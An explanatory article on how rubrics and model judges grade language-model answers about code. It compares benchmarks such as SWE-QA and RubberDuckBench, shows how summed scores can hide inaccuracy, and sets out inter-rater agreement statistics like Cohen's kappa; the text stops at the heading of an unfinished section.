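# Grading language-model answers about code for accuracy, coherence and completeness, and how far the grades can be trusted

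## What it means to grade an answer about code

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, can explain software as well as write it. A developer who takes over a project may ask one how a function behaves, why an earlier programmer designed it that way, or which of the project's thousands of files contain a feature. The model answers in prose, and a person or another language model can grade the answer to judge how good it is. Most evaluators use a rubric, a written set of criteria with rules for turning an answer into a score. Each criterion is one thing the grader checks or rates, commonly accuracy, completeness or coherence.

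For *SWE-QA*, Peng, Shi and colleagues (2025) extracted 127,415 questions from the public discussion threads of 12 open-source projects to find out what developers ask. Two people sorted an initial thousand by hand, and a language model sorted the rest. About 35% of the questions asked how something works, 28% where it is, 23% why it is that way, and 13% what it is. The team then wrote 720 questions of its own on the same pattern. Answering one takes, on average, code from nearly nine functions spread over three files, so a grader who wants to verify an answer independently has to read a lot of code.

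### A question about a C++ map

A smaller example shows most of the difficulties. *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammad, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 15 questions built from comments that programmers left on one another's proposed changes to open-source code. One comment comes from Mantid, a scientific software project written partly in C++. A reviewer asked about a line that read from a map with `at`, when C++ also offers the shorter notation `[]`. The change's author replied that the surrounding method was `const`. Mohammad and colleagues turned the exchange into a question for a coding assistant: does reading the map with `at` differ from reading it with `[]` in this method?

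A C++ map stores values under keys, and a program can look up a value by its key with `at` or `[]`. Both return the same value when the key is in the map. When the key is missing, `[]` first adds it with a default value, according to the chapter *22 Containers library* of the draft C++ standard, so code intended only to read the map also changes it. `at` instead leaves the map unchanged and throws an exception, an error signal that ends the program unless other code catches it. Microsoft's *The operations for reading and writing single elements for C++ standard library maps* (2024) lists `at` under "read, throw if missing" and `[]` under "read, create if missing", and warns that `[]` is the most convenient notation but often not what the programmer wants.

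The word `const` brings in a second difference. A programmer who marks a method `const` declares that it will not change the object it belongs to. The compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, enforces that declaration: as *Const Correctness*, a guide on the Standard C++ Foundation's website, explains, an attempt to call a modifying method on a `const` object fails at compile time, before the program ever runs. Since `[]` may add a key, it has no `const` version, and a `const` method that uses it on one of the object's own maps will not compile. `at` does have a `const` version. (There is an exception. A programmer can label a map `mutable`, which exempts it from the check, so the usual statement that `[]` cannot appear in a `const` method is slightly too strong.)

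According to Mohammad and colleagues, the program never looks up a key that the map lacks in the Mantid method. The two notations would therefore read the same value here, although they differ in general. However, swapping one for the other would produce code that does not compile.

### Why tests and word overlap fail

Evaluators usually grade model-written code by running it. They feed the program inputs, compare its outputs with the expected ones, and count the passes. An explanation of the `at` line has no outputs to compare, so someone or something must read the prose and decide whether it states the facts it should. Tests can still help establish those facts. Mohammad and colleagues wrote small runnable examples for each question to confirm the right answer.

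An older shortcut is to compare the candidate answer's wording with that of a reference answer, which the evaluators have already accepted as correct. BLEU, a measure devised in 2002 for machine translation, calculates what proportion of the candidate's sequences of one, two, three and four words also occur in the reference. It combines the four proportions into a score between 0 and 1, with a penalty for candidates that are too short.

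Scoring an answer by its word overlap with a reference answer fails on the map question. Mohammad and colleagues point out that an assistant could equally well reply "yes", there is a difference if the key is not in the map, or "no", there is none if it is. Suppose the reference answer is "No, there is no difference if the key is in the map." The answer "Yes, there is a difference if the key is not in the map" is true. The answer "No, there is no difference if the key is not in the map" is false, because in that case one notation throws an exception and the other inserts a key. Ignoring punctuation and capitals, the true answer gets a BLEU score of about 0.43 and the false one about 0.76, because the false one differs from the reference only by the word "not".

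A longer reference answer, or several alternative ones, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it, because BLEU gives a negation no more weight than any other word. Strich, Schneider and colleagues (2024) rejected BLEU and a related measure, ROUGE, in *On Improving Repository-Level Code QA for Large Language Models*, because an answer's resemblance to a human-written one may have nothing to do with whether it is correct.

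### Accuracy, completeness and coherence

A grader has to read the answer and judge its accuracy, completeness and coherence. An answer is accurate if what it says about the code is true, which many papers call "correctness". It is complete if it contains everything the question calls for. It is coherent if its parts follow from one another and form an orderly explanation. Some papers call coherence "reasoning". The invented answers below show how an answer can fail on one of these criteria while passing on the other two.

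| Invented answer to the map question | Fails on |
|---|---|
| Yes. If the key is missing, `[]` inserts it with a default value and `at` throws an exception. Here the key is always present, so that difference never shows. But this method is `const` and `[]` has no `const` version, so swapping it in would stop the code compiling. | Nothing |
| Yes. If the key is missing, `[]` inserts it with a default value and `at` returns an empty value. Here the key is always present, so that difference never shows. But this method is `const` and `[]` has no `const` version, so swapping it in would stop the code compiling. | Accuracy |
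| Yes. This method is `const` and `[]` has no `const` version, so swapping it in would stop the code compiling. | Completeness |
| That difference never shows. `[]` has no `const` version. If the key is missing, `at` throws an exception. Swapping it in would stop the code compiling. Here the key is always present. Yes. `[]` inserts a missing key with a default value. This method is `const`. | Coherence |

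The last answer is artificial, since language models seldom shuffle their sentences. When a fluent answer is incoherent, it is more likely to give a reason that doesn't support its conclusion. An assistant might write that the key is always present and that `[]` therefore has no `const` version. Both claims are true, but the second doesn't follow from the first. One grader could mark this down for coherence. Another could mark it down for accuracy, since the "therefore" is itself a claim about C++. Coherence is just as hard to separate from readability. Peng and colleagues score five criteria, including clarity, which covers organisation, and coherence, which covers only the logic of the reasoning. Under their scheme, the shuffled answer would lose marks on both.

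Completeness has a different weakness, because whoever draws up the list of expected points must decide what the question calls for. *761. unordered_map needs an at() member function*, an entry in the C++ library issues list, gives a further reason to use `at`, which is that it works even when the stored type has no default value to insert. This is a real difference between the two notations, and the first answer in the table leaves it out. Most C++ programmers would probably forgive the omission, since the reviewer's question did not depend on it, but a grader cannot tell that from the definition of completeness.

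In real answers the criteria are often harder to separate. Peng and colleagues describe a question about Sphinx, a documentation tool, which asked how a particular test connects to the part of the program that handles translations. GPT-5.1, using an agent framework that let it search the files, gave a reply that scored high on clarity and relevance but got 5 out of 20 for correctness and 4 out of 20 for completeness. The reply described the overall architecture correctly and then credited the work to the wrong component, never mentioning the class and methods that do it. This one mistake lowered both scores, because a model that looks in the wrong place will make false claims about the code it found and leave out the code that matters.

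### Raters, reference answers and rubrics

A rater is the person or model that gives the score, and a language model in that role is a model judge. Raters use one of two kinds of rubric. A general rubric has the same criteria for every question. Peng and colleagues use this kind. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives the question, a reference answer and the candidate answer, and gives up to 20 points on each of the five criteria. A question-specific rubric lists the facts that the answer to one question should contain. Mohammad and colleagues wrote one for each of their 15 questions. Their rubric for the map question gives seven points in total for stating whether the notations differ, how each treats a missing key, and what `const` permits.

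Both kinds exist largely because question-specific rubrics take so long to write. Mohammad and colleagues spent an average of 12 person-hours writing and refining each one. At that rate, rubrics for all 720 of Peng and colleagues' questions would take 8,640 hours, or more than four years of one person's full-time work.

The general rubric takes less work to write because it leaves the facts to the reference answer. That answer therefore has to be right. Peng and colleagues had a language model draft each reference from code it had retrieved, with help from experienced developers. Two experts then checked every question, and a third joined them when they disagreed seriously. Even with this care, any fact they all missed is also missing from the reference the judge uses to grade answers.

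### History of the categories

The categories are older than chat assistants. Researchers who built programs to write code comments automatically (short notes in the source code explaining what a piece of it does) asked programmers to rate the comments for accuracy, content adequacy and conciseness. Content adequacy, which is whether the comment leaves out something important, is close to what evaluators now call completeness. Peng and colleagues' five criteria do not include a separate one for conciseness.

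Coherence came from the evaluation of automatic text summaries. A program that combines sentences from different parts of a document can produce a summary that makes little sense even though every sentence is true, so graders needed a separate score for how well the sentences fit together. Peng and colleagues draw on both traditions in their human ratings, citing as precedents a 2024 study of generated code comments by Geng and colleagues and *G-Eval*, a 2023 method by Liu and colleagues for grading generated text with GPT-4.

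Language models became more widely used as judges from 2023. That year, according to Strich and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues described three forms of the method: the judge picks the better of two answers, scores a single answer, or grades with a reference solution. Strich and colleagues mainly used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, to choose between pairs of answers to 325 questions about Spyder, a program for editing Python code. They also gave the judge the correct answer to each question.

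### Reliability and validity

A set of grades is reliable if raters agree, with one another or with themselves on a second reading, and valid if the scores measure what they are meant to measure. Agreement statistics are easy to report, but validity is harder to establish because it requires some evidence about the answer from outside the grading, such as a runnable example or the opinion of someone who knows the code well.

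Poor agreement between raters is evidence that their grades are not valid. If one rater gives an answer 5 out of 20 for accuracy and another gives it 15, at least one of them is wrong about the code or the scale. Good agreement is much weaker evidence that grades are valid. Suppose the reference answer to the map question were only "No, because the key is always there", and two raters used it to grade an answer that says "Yes, because `[]` would not compile in this method". Both might deduct the same number of marks for contradicting the reference, and so agree perfectly, even though the answer is true and useful.

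Peng and colleagues instruct their judge to lower the score for any deviation from the reference answer. This probably makes its grades more consistent, but errors in the reference can make them wrong. The three software engineers they recruited to check the judge's results were shown the same reference answers. An error in a reference could therefore bias the engineers and the judge in the same direction, and comparing the two would not reveal it.

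Question-specific rubrics have the same problem. In *RubberDuckBench*, three authors graded every answer and agreed almost perfectly, but they used rubrics their own team had written. Their agreement is good evidence that people who know a rubric intimately apply it alike, but little evidence that its points are the ones a developer needed. Mohammad and colleagues accept that a qualified "no" can be a right answer to the map question, yet their rubric deducts two of the seven points from an answer that "incorrectly" denies any difference. Raters must decide which denials are incorrect. If they all treated every "no" as incorrect, their scores would match, but a right answer would still lose marks.

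## How rubrics define the categories and turn them into scores

Two research teams can both measure accuracy and completeness and still give the same answer very different marks, because each team decides how much a false statement or a missing fact should lower the mark. Six benchmarks (fixed sets of questions, each with a method for scoring the answers) take three approaches. Four use general scales, on which a judge rates every answer for qualities such as accuracy and clarity. Mohammad and colleagues start each answer on full marks and take points off for particular faults. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of yes/no items for each question and passes an answer only if it meets every one.

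### General scales

Peng and colleagues' rubric has five criteria: accuracy, completeness, relevance, clarity and coherence. The lowest score on each is 1, and the scores add up to a total out of 100, so even a worthless answer gets 5. A line of text, called a scale description, defines each band of scores. The table paraphrases the descriptions for accuracy and completeness.

| Score | Accuracy | Completeness |
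|---|---|---|
| 20 | Every core point and detail is right and matches the reference answer | Covers every key point in the same depth as the reference answer |
| 16–19 | Only trivial inaccuracies | Covers most key points but lacks some information that matters |
| 12–15 | Some errors or omissions that affect understanding | Lacks several important points |
| 8–11 | Several errors or ambiguities about the core information | Lacks most of the important information |
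| 4–7 | Many errors; misleading | Covers very little of the relevant information |
| 1–3 | Completely wrong or misleading | Covers almost nothing relevant |

The rubric is stricter about accuracy than about completeness. An answer with any noticeable error gets at most 15 for accuracy, but an answer that leaves out something important can still get 16 or more for completeness.

Peng and colleagues also tell the judge how to use the scales. It should compare the answer with the reference point by point, keep scores of 16 and above for nearly perfect answers, and give mediocre ones 8 to 15. If two bands seem to fit, it must choose the lower one. It should also mark down an answer that is much shorter or less detailed than the reference. The references average 267 words, so a two-sentence reply to a simple question could lose marks for being short. The judge returns five numbers and no explanation,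 so nobody can check afterwards which sentence lowered the scores.

The judge grades each answer five times, and the majority score on each criterion is used as the final score. With 20 possible scores, the five gradings may well produce no majority, and the paper does not explain what happens then.

Peng and colleagues call the fifth criterion "coherence" in their text and in the judge's instructions, but "reasoning" in their results tables. An explanation can be coherent, with each step following from the one before, but most people would hesitate to call it good reasoning if it starts from a false claim about the code. The scale descriptions are closer to coherence, since they mention logical jumps and poor organisation but not false premises.

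Lyu, Cai and colleagues (*SWE-QA-Pro*, 2026) adapted this rubric for 260 questions about lesser-known Python projects. They kept the five criteria, called the fifth "reasoning" throughout, and shortened the scales to 1–10, for a total out of 50. Their judge, GPT-5, grades each answer three times, and they average the scores, which works even when no score has a majority. They tell the judge that a 5 represents an average, imperfect answer and that only clearly strong answers deserve more than 7.

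The other two benchmarks don't score coherence separately. *CoReQA*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, rates accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity from 1 to 10, with a description for every two points. An answer that is mainly accurate but contains some factual errors gets 5 or 6 for accuracy, and one with only minor inaccuracies gets 7 or 8. Clarity covers both the logic of an answer and how easy it is to read. Unlike Peng and colleagues, Chen, Zhao and colleagues have the judge work through the comparison before it scores. For completeness, the judge first identifies the key components of the reference and then looks for any that the answer lacks. They average two gradings and report the four scores without a total. Three models that had to answer without seeing the project's code (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and Gemini 1.5, all now old) gave answers that were much clearer than they were complete,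 averaging 8.09 for clarity, 7.33 for relevance, 6.37 for accuracy and 5.70 for completeness.

*Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. Its judges rate correctness, completeness, faithfulness and conciseness from 1 to 10. Faithfulness usually means that an answer adds nothing to the material it draws on. The results section on "LLM accuracy" gives one average score per model, such as 6.94 for GPT-4o, with no breakdown by criterion, so a reader cannot tell whether the model lost marks for false statements or for long-windedness. Because conciseness counts, a brief answer that would lose marks under Peng and colleagues' instructions could gain some here.

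### Point deduction

Mohammad and colleagues' rubric for the C++ map question has three criteria, each with its own deductions.

| Criterion | Points | Deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether `at` and `[]` differ | 2 | 1 if the answer does not commit itself; 2 if it wrongly denies a difference |
| Missing keys | 3 | 1 if it does not mention that the notations treat missing keys differently; 1 if it does not mention that this code never looks up a missing key; 2 if it implies that missing keys are a real concern here |
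| `const` methods | 2 | 1 if it does not mention that the method is `const`; 1 if it does not explain that `[]` cannot appear in such a method |

False statements generally lower a score more than omissions do, as in the first row. This is sensible for a coding assistant, because a developer who notices a gap can look up the missing fact but has no reason to check a false statement made confidently.

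Models can lose more marks to omissions than to false statements, even though false statements carry the heavier penalty. Of the 20 models that Mohammad and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 Coder lost the most to false statements, at 17.8 percentage points. Its overall score was 49.7%, so it must have lost about another 32 points to omissions.

Three of the authors worked on the rubrics. They read the project and the original discussion, drafted criteria individually and then agreed on a common version. They tested this draft on a random sample of model answers and revised it wherever it did not cover what the models had written. They borrowed this step from the Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary school students take for university credit and whose markers must apply one scheme to many differently worded answers. The testing and revision are partly why each rubric took 12 person-hours.

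The rubric's more specific deductions, such as the one for treating missing keys as a real concern, probably came from refining it on real answers, since few people would think of them before seeing a model make the mistake. However, the finished rubric reflects the mistakes of the models in the sample. A newer model may make mistakes that the rubric does not cover, and the raters would then have no deduction to apply.

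### Yes/no items

Raghavendra and colleagues at Scale AI have 124 questions about open-source projects, whose rubrics average 10.5 items. To answer a question, a model has to explore the project, run it and report what it observes. One question is about Grafana, a program for monitoring computer systems. A newcomer to the project wants to know how Grafana decides which alert rules to evaluate next when it is overloaded, whether a cancelled evaluation leaves anything behind, and whether results ever appear out of order. The rubric has eleven items. Among other things, an answer must report how the scheduler chooses its next task, identify where that choice first becomes visible at runtime, and describe how an overloaded run differs from a normal one.

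The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, answers yes or no to each item. Raghavendra and colleagues print the instructions they give it for a related set of tasks, on restructuring code. Under these instructions, the judge must check only whether the submission does what the item describes, without forming its own view of the quality. The submission must meet every check in an item, but if the item lists examples after words like "such as", one example is enough. Some items describe things a submission should not do. The judge answers yes if the submission does them, and a separate scoring step turns that yes into a failure.

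An answer to a codebase question passes only if it satisfies every rubric item. One question asks why SimpleLogin, an email-forwarding service, sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. The reference answer includes three observations from the running program. GPT-5.4 made two of them precisely. It set up a database, created two contacts that shared a reply address, sent four test replies and recorded where each one went. It never tested what happens when a reply matches no contact, so its answer failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code and met a third of the rubric. Its answer also failed, so the pass rate does not distinguish between the two.

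Each question's author had to supply a reference solution that passes every check before the question was included, so at least one passing answer always exists. Three experts also reviewed each question, and the team dropped any item that at least two of them found invalid, ambiguous or over-prescriptive. Some debatable items remain. For example, the last item in the Grafana rubric requires the answer to report how the program retries failed evaluations, but the newcomer never mentions retries. An answer could cover everything the newcomer asked about and still fail.

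All eleven Grafana items describe things the answer should contain, so an answer that meets them passes even if it makes a false claim about some other part of the program. Accuracy on the items themselves also depends on how the judge reads them. One item requires the answer to report whether results appear out of order, but gives the right finding only as an example in brackets. A judge that took the instructions about examples literally could accept a wrong report.

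### One answer under the three designs

The following invented answer to the map question is true but incomplete:

> Yes, they differ. If the key is missing, `at` throws an exception, while `[]` inserts the key with a default value.

Under Mohammad and colleagues' rubric, the answer earns 4 of the 7 points. It gets both points for stating that the notations differ. It loses one of the three points on missing keys because it does not mention that this code never looks up a missing key. It loses both points on `const`, which it does not mention.

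Even this detailed rubric leaves room for judgement. The score of 4 assumes that the rater reads the sentence about missing keys as a general fact about C++. A stricter rater might read it as a hint that keys could be missing in this method, since the developer asked about this method and the answer discusses nothing else. That rater would apply the two-point deduction. The total would be 3 if this replaces the one-point deduction for not mentioning that the key is always present, and 2 if the rater applies both.

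The answer would probably do better under Peng and colleagues' scales. This example assumes that the reference is the fully correct answer in the earlier table of invented answers. Every sentence in the short answer is true, so a judge could consider 16–19 for accuracy. However, the 12–15 band includes omissions that affect understanding, and a developer who never learns about `const` could swap in `[]` and break the build. A judge in doubt between the two bands should choose 12–15. For completeness, the choice might be between 12–15 and 8–11, and the judge should again choose the lower band. If the judge then gives 16 to 20 each for relevance, clarity and coherence, the total is 68 to 86 out of 100, compared with 57% for four points out of seven.

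To apply the all-items rule, one can turn Mohammad and colleagues' points into five yes/no items. The answer should state that the notations differ, explain how each treats a missing key, state that this code never looks up a missing key, mention that the method is `const`, and explain that `[]` cannot appear there. The short answer meets two of the five and fails. An answer that omitted only the fact that this code never looks up a missing key would also fail, although it would earn 6 of the 7 points.

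### What adding the scores hides

Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2 averaged only 7.41 out of 20 for accuracy and 4.93 for completeness on Peng and colleagues' questions when it had to answer without access to the project's code. On the scale, a completeness score of about 5 means that an answer covers very little of the relevant information. Yet Kimi K2's total was 51.47 out of 100, which sounds as if it got about half of the material right.

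Kimi K2 averaged 15.23 for relevance and 15.75 for clarity, a combined 30.98 points, or 60% of its total score. Accuracy and completeness together contributed 12.34 points, and coherence contributed the remaining 8.15.

A model can score well for relevance and clarity without knowing anything about the code, because it only has to stay on topic and write readable prose. The six models that Peng and colleagues tested each got between 29 and 33 points from these two criteria without access to the code. About 30 points of the total therefore have little to do with whether the answers are right.

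This base makes improvements look smaller than they are. With SWE-agent, a program that lets a model search and read a project's files, Kimi K2's accuracy rose from 7.41 to 11.84 and its completeness from 4.93 to 11.72, while its clarity fell slightly. Completeness more than doubled, but the total rose by less than a third, to 67.72.

Lyu and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with and without the ability to explore the code, and one total moved in the wrong direction.

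| Llama 3.3 70B | Accuracy | Completeness | Relevance | Clarity | Reasoning | Total out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the code | 2.34 | 1.75 | 8.68 | 8.47 | 3.08 | 24.32 |
| Exploring the code | 2.84 | 2.11 | 8.09 | 7.18 | 3.51 | 23.73 |

Access to the code made the answers slightly more accurate, more complete and better reasoned, but it also made them less clear and less focused, so the total score fell. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that exploring the code had made the model worse.

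A total allows a simple ranking and gives credit for clarity. A clear answer is more useful to a developer than a muddled one with the same content. But adding the scores also lets a point for clarity make up for a point lost on accuracy, and a developer cannot use a clear answer that is wrong. Peng and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues publish the separate scores, so their readers can find answers that are clear but wrong. The single averages that Alebachew and colleagues report do not allow this check.

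### When a missing caveat is an error

Adding scores also assumes that the criteria measure different things, but they often overlap, most commonly when an answer leaves out a caveat. For example, the claim that `[]` cannot appear in a `const` method overlooks maps labelled `mutable`. One grader might call this an omission because the claim is right for ordinary maps and the exception is rare, while another might call it an error because the claim is false as stated. Mohammad and colleagues' rubric contains the same unqualified claim, so their raters would probably give it full marks.

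A small change in wording can turn an omission into a falsehood. The short answer in the worked example omits `const` but makes no false statement. If it said, "They differ only if the key is missing," it would be false, because the two notations also differ in whether the method will compile. Mohammad and colleagues intend falsehoods to lose more points than omissions, but the heavier penalty applies only to falsehoods listed in their rubric, and this one is not listed. The answer would still lose just two points, for not discussing `const`.

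In Peng and colleagues' rubric, accuracy overlaps with completeness because the 12–15 band for accuracy mentions omissions. A judge that follows the rubric can mark down the same gap under both. Lyu and colleagues' scale also mentions omissions in its description of an accuracy score of 6 or 7. A low accuracy score in either benchmark may therefore mean that the answers were false, incomplete, or a mixture of the two. Chen and colleagues separate the two criteria more carefully, because all five of their descriptions for accuracy refer only to factual errors.

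Coherence may also overlap with accuracy. When Kimi K2 gained access to the code through SWE-agent, its coherence score rose from 8.15 to 13.80, while its clarity score fell. It is not obvious why access to facts alone would improve the model's logic so much. Without evidence, a model may fill the gaps with arguments that do not hold together. Or the judge may mark down reasoning whenever its facts are wrong, so that one factual error about the code lowers both the accuracy and coherence scores. The published scores fit both explanations.

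Double counting does no harm under the all-items rule, because one failed item is enough to fail the answer. However, the result no longer shows what was wrong. Raghavendra and colleagues recovered some of this information by having another model, Claude Opus 4.6, sort the failed items of the best systems into four categories. The GPT models failed mostly because information was missing or incomplete. For the Claude models, the most common problem, at 46% of failures, was that the answer explained the code without any evidence from running it. Such an explanation may be entirely true, so this failure does not fit neatly under accuracy or completeness.

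General scales would have much less overlap if graders took marks off for accuracy when a statement is false as written, and for completeness when everything in the answer is true but the reader needs more. Each fault would then count once. Graders would still disagree about how literally to read a sentence, as they might with the `mutable` exception, but the disagreement would be about the answer rather than the meaning of the criteria.

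### Weights, minimum scores and partial credit

One remedy for misleading totals is to give accuracy more weight. Lyu and colleagues did so when they used a judge's scores to train a small model of their own. During training, the model produced answers, a judge scored them, and the training procedure made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If clarity had counted as much as accuracy, the model might have learned to write fluent but wrong answers. They therefore calculated the reward as

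reward = (0.3 × accuracy + 0.2 × completeness + 0.2 × relevance + 0.1 × clarity + 0.2 × reasoning) ÷ 10

with each score between 1 and 10. For the totals in their benchmark, they went back to counting the five criteria equally.

The weights would have changed the conclusion about Llama 3.3 70B. Its weighted average is 4.25 out of 10 without the code and 4.31 with it, so exploring the code counts as a small improvement. The weights make less difference for Kimi K2, lowering its total on Peng and colleagues' questions only from 51 to 47 out of 100, because relevance and clarity still make up 30% of the weight. Leaving out those two criteria would lower the total to 34.

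The usual objection to weights is that they are arbitrary. Lyu and colleagues explain why accuracy should count for more than clarity, but not why it should count three times as much. A developer looking for a security flaw and a student learning the code would reasonably choose different weights. Equal weights are just as arbitrary, and so are the points in a question-specific rubric, where someone had to decide that missing keys deserve three points and `const` two. Overlap between categories is a more serious problem, because if omissions lower both accuracy and completeness, they count for more than the formula shows.

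A minimum score would be a stronger remedy. An evaluator could rule that an answer with less than 12 out of 20 for accuracy fails whatever its other scores, so that good prose could no longer make up for false statements. None of the four benchmarks with general scales has such a rule. Such a minimum would magnify small differences between raters, since an 11 would fail and a 12 would pass. Peng and colleagues' instruction to choose the lower band when in doubt would cause borderline answers to fail. A minimum also makes sense only if the accuracy score measures accuracy alone. If the judge put the short answer about the map in the 12–15 band for its omissions, a minimum of 16 would fail it even though it contains no false statement.

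The all-items rule goes further and gives no partial credit. Its main advantage is that a pass means the answer contained everything on the list. But passing gets harder as the list grows. If a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each of ten items, it will meet all ten only about 60% of the time. The judge's mistakes also accumulate. A judge that wrongly rejects one satisfied item in a hundred would fail about 10% of perfect answers to the eleven-item Grafana question.

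Partial credit is more lenient on both counts, and with few questions it may be the only way to tell models apart. Mohammad and colleagues tested 20 models, most of them released in 2025, which averaged 60% of the available points. Grok 4 scored highest, at 69%. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 got full marks in all three attempts on only two of the 15 questions, and most of the other models did so on none. Pass-or-fail scoring alone would therefore have left most of the models tied at zero. Reporting only the average could also mislead, because readers might take Grok 4's score to mean that it answers two questions in three properly. The all-items rule becomes more informative with more questions and stronger models. On Raghavendra and colleagues' 124 codebase questions, the pass rates of models available in spring 2026 ranged from 8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 41% for GPT-5.4.

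## How agreement between raters is calculated, and what the figures hide

A pass rate of 41% or an accuracy score of 12 out of 20 means little if another rater, using the same rubric on the same answers, would have produced a very different number. Evaluators therefore have two or more raters grade the same answers and calculate how closely the grades match. The choice of statistic matters, because the same grades can score a perfect 1 on one statistic and below 0 on another. The statistics differ in how they treat near misses and matches that happen by chance, and some stay high even when one rater is consistently much stricter than the other.

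### Percentage agreement

The simplest statistic is the percentage of judgments on which two raters gave the same score, but raters can match by luck. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a lecture by the statistician Martin Bland, describes reviewers who judged whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of reviewers agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of the cases. Two reviewers who tossed coins would agree on about half the cases, and two who each said "appropriate" at random 80% of the time would agree on about 68%, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A reader cannot tell whether the pair at 60% did better or worse than chance without knowing how often the reviewers said "appropriate".

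### Cohen's kappa and skewed scores

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each gave the same number of yeses and noes but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when their agreement equals chance agreement, and negative when it is lower.

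Suppose two raters each make 100 yes/no judgments about whether answers state a required fact. The table gives two possible sets of results.

| | Both yes | Both no | Only first rater yes | Only second rater yes | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly yes | 80 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 85% | 78% | 0.32 |
| Evenly split | 45 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |

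The raters disagree 15 times out of 100 in both sets, so their observed agreement is 0.85. In the mostly-yes set, the first rater says yes 90 times and the second 85 times. Chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. In the evenly split set, the raters say yes 55 and 50 times, which gives a chance agreement of 0.50 and a kappa of 0.70, more than twice as high.

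The low figure does reflect a real problem. In the mostly-yes set, at least one rater said no to 20 answers, and both said no to only five of them. An evaluator looking for the bad answers could not rely on either rater alone.

But kappa also depends on which answers the raters grade. If two raters each judge 92% of answers correctly, whether the right verdict is yes or no, and make their mistakes independently, they will agree about 85% of the time on any set of answers. Their kappa will be 0.71 if half the answers deserve a yes, but only 0.31 if 95% do. A team that checks its judge on a weak model's answers and then on a much stronger model's could therefore see kappa fall sharply even though the judge has not changed.

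In *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, the statistician Kilem Gwet reviews kappa's limitations and several rival statistics. One fixes chance agreement at 50% for yes/no judgments, however often the raters say yes, which gives both sets in the table 0.70. Gwet's own statistic, AC1, calculates chance agreement as 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of yeses, so chance agreement shrinks as the scores become more skewed. AC1 is 0.81 for the mostly-yes set and 0.70 for the evenly split one, the reverse of kappa's order.

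However, these alternatives can give a high score to a judge that cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose a person says yes to 90 of 100 items, and a model judge says yes to all 100 regardless of their content. Kappa is 0, as it should be, but the figure is 0.80 with chance agreement fixed at 50%, and AC1 is 0.89.

A more informative proposal is to report agreement on yes and on no separately. Agreement on no is twice the number of items both raters rejected, divided by the total number of noes the two raters gave. In the mostly-yes set this is 10 ÷ 25, or 40%, while agreement on yes is 91%. In the evenly split set, the two figures are 84% and 86%. The judge that approves everything gets 0% for agreement on no. A reader who has both percentages, or better still the four counts, can see how well the raters agree on failures, which matters most when failures are rare.

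Kappa can also be higher when one rater is more lenient than the other. Suppose two raters agree on 70 of 100 items, both saying yes to 50 and no to 20. If each rater alone says yes to 15 of the other 30, kappa is 0.34. If the first rater says yes to all 30 and the second says no, kappa rises to 0.40, because the raters now say yes 80 and 50 times instead of 65 times each, which lowers the agreement expected by chance. A higher kappa therefore does not rule out a systematic difference in strictness.

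### Credit for near misses

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, so on a ten-point scale, a 7 against an 8 lowers it as much as a 1 against a 10. In *Weighted kappa*, Cohen (1968) introduced a version that gives partial credit. The formula is the same, but each pair of scores gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the observed and chance agreement are averages of those weights.

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for some disagreements, and someone has to choose how much. In *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969) worked through an invented example in which two raters sort 200 cases into three categories. The raters agree on 70% of the cases, and plain kappa is 0.43. Weighted kappa is 0.51 when the weights give no credit for confusing the first category with the second, 0.44 for the first with the third, and 0.67 for the second with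 the third.

Most researchers weight numeric scales in one of two standard ways. Linear weights reduce the credit in proportion to the distance between the scores, and quadratic weights in proportion to its square. The difference between the two weightings is large on a ten-point scale.

| Distance between the two scores | Credit with linear weights | Credit with quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|
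| 0 points | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 point | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 2 points | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 3 points | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 9 points | 0.00 | 0.00 |

*Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui, 2026) reports kappa both without weights and with quadratic weights for the same grades. Llama 3.1 70B graded programmers' code review comments, and two of the researchers graded 100 of them by hand, settling their differences by discussion. Kappa between the model's grades and the agreed human grades was 0.64 without weights and 0.97 with quadratic weights for clarity, and 0.76 and 0.97 for conciseness.

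Both figures are correct. Quadratically weighted kappa is 1 minus a fraction, the average squared difference between the raters' scores over the average expected by chance. Suppose the raters give identical scores to 70 comments and differ by one point on the other 30. The average squared difference is 0.3. If their scores vary widely enough for random pairing to give an average of 10, kappa is 1 − 0.3 ÷ 10, or 0.97. Ben Sghaier and colleagues reasonably conclude that most of their judge's disagreements were small. The 0.97 would mislead only someone who needed the exact score, for example to apply a cut-off. The researchers later applied one, sorting comments into good and poor at a score of 7, where a one-point difference can change the result.

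They also had two newer models, MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-5-nano, score 1,668 of the comments. The newer models' scores had rank correlations with Llama's of about 0.6 for relevance, 0.5 for clarity and only 0.33 to 0.34 for conciseness. A rank correlation is 1 when two raters put the items in the same order and near 0 when their orders are unrelated. The near-perfect match with people on conciseness is hard to reconcile with such a weak match between models. The 1,668 comments were a selected group, and if they were all of similar quality, small differences in scoring would easily have changed their order. Or the newer models may have graded conciseness differently.

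### More than two raters

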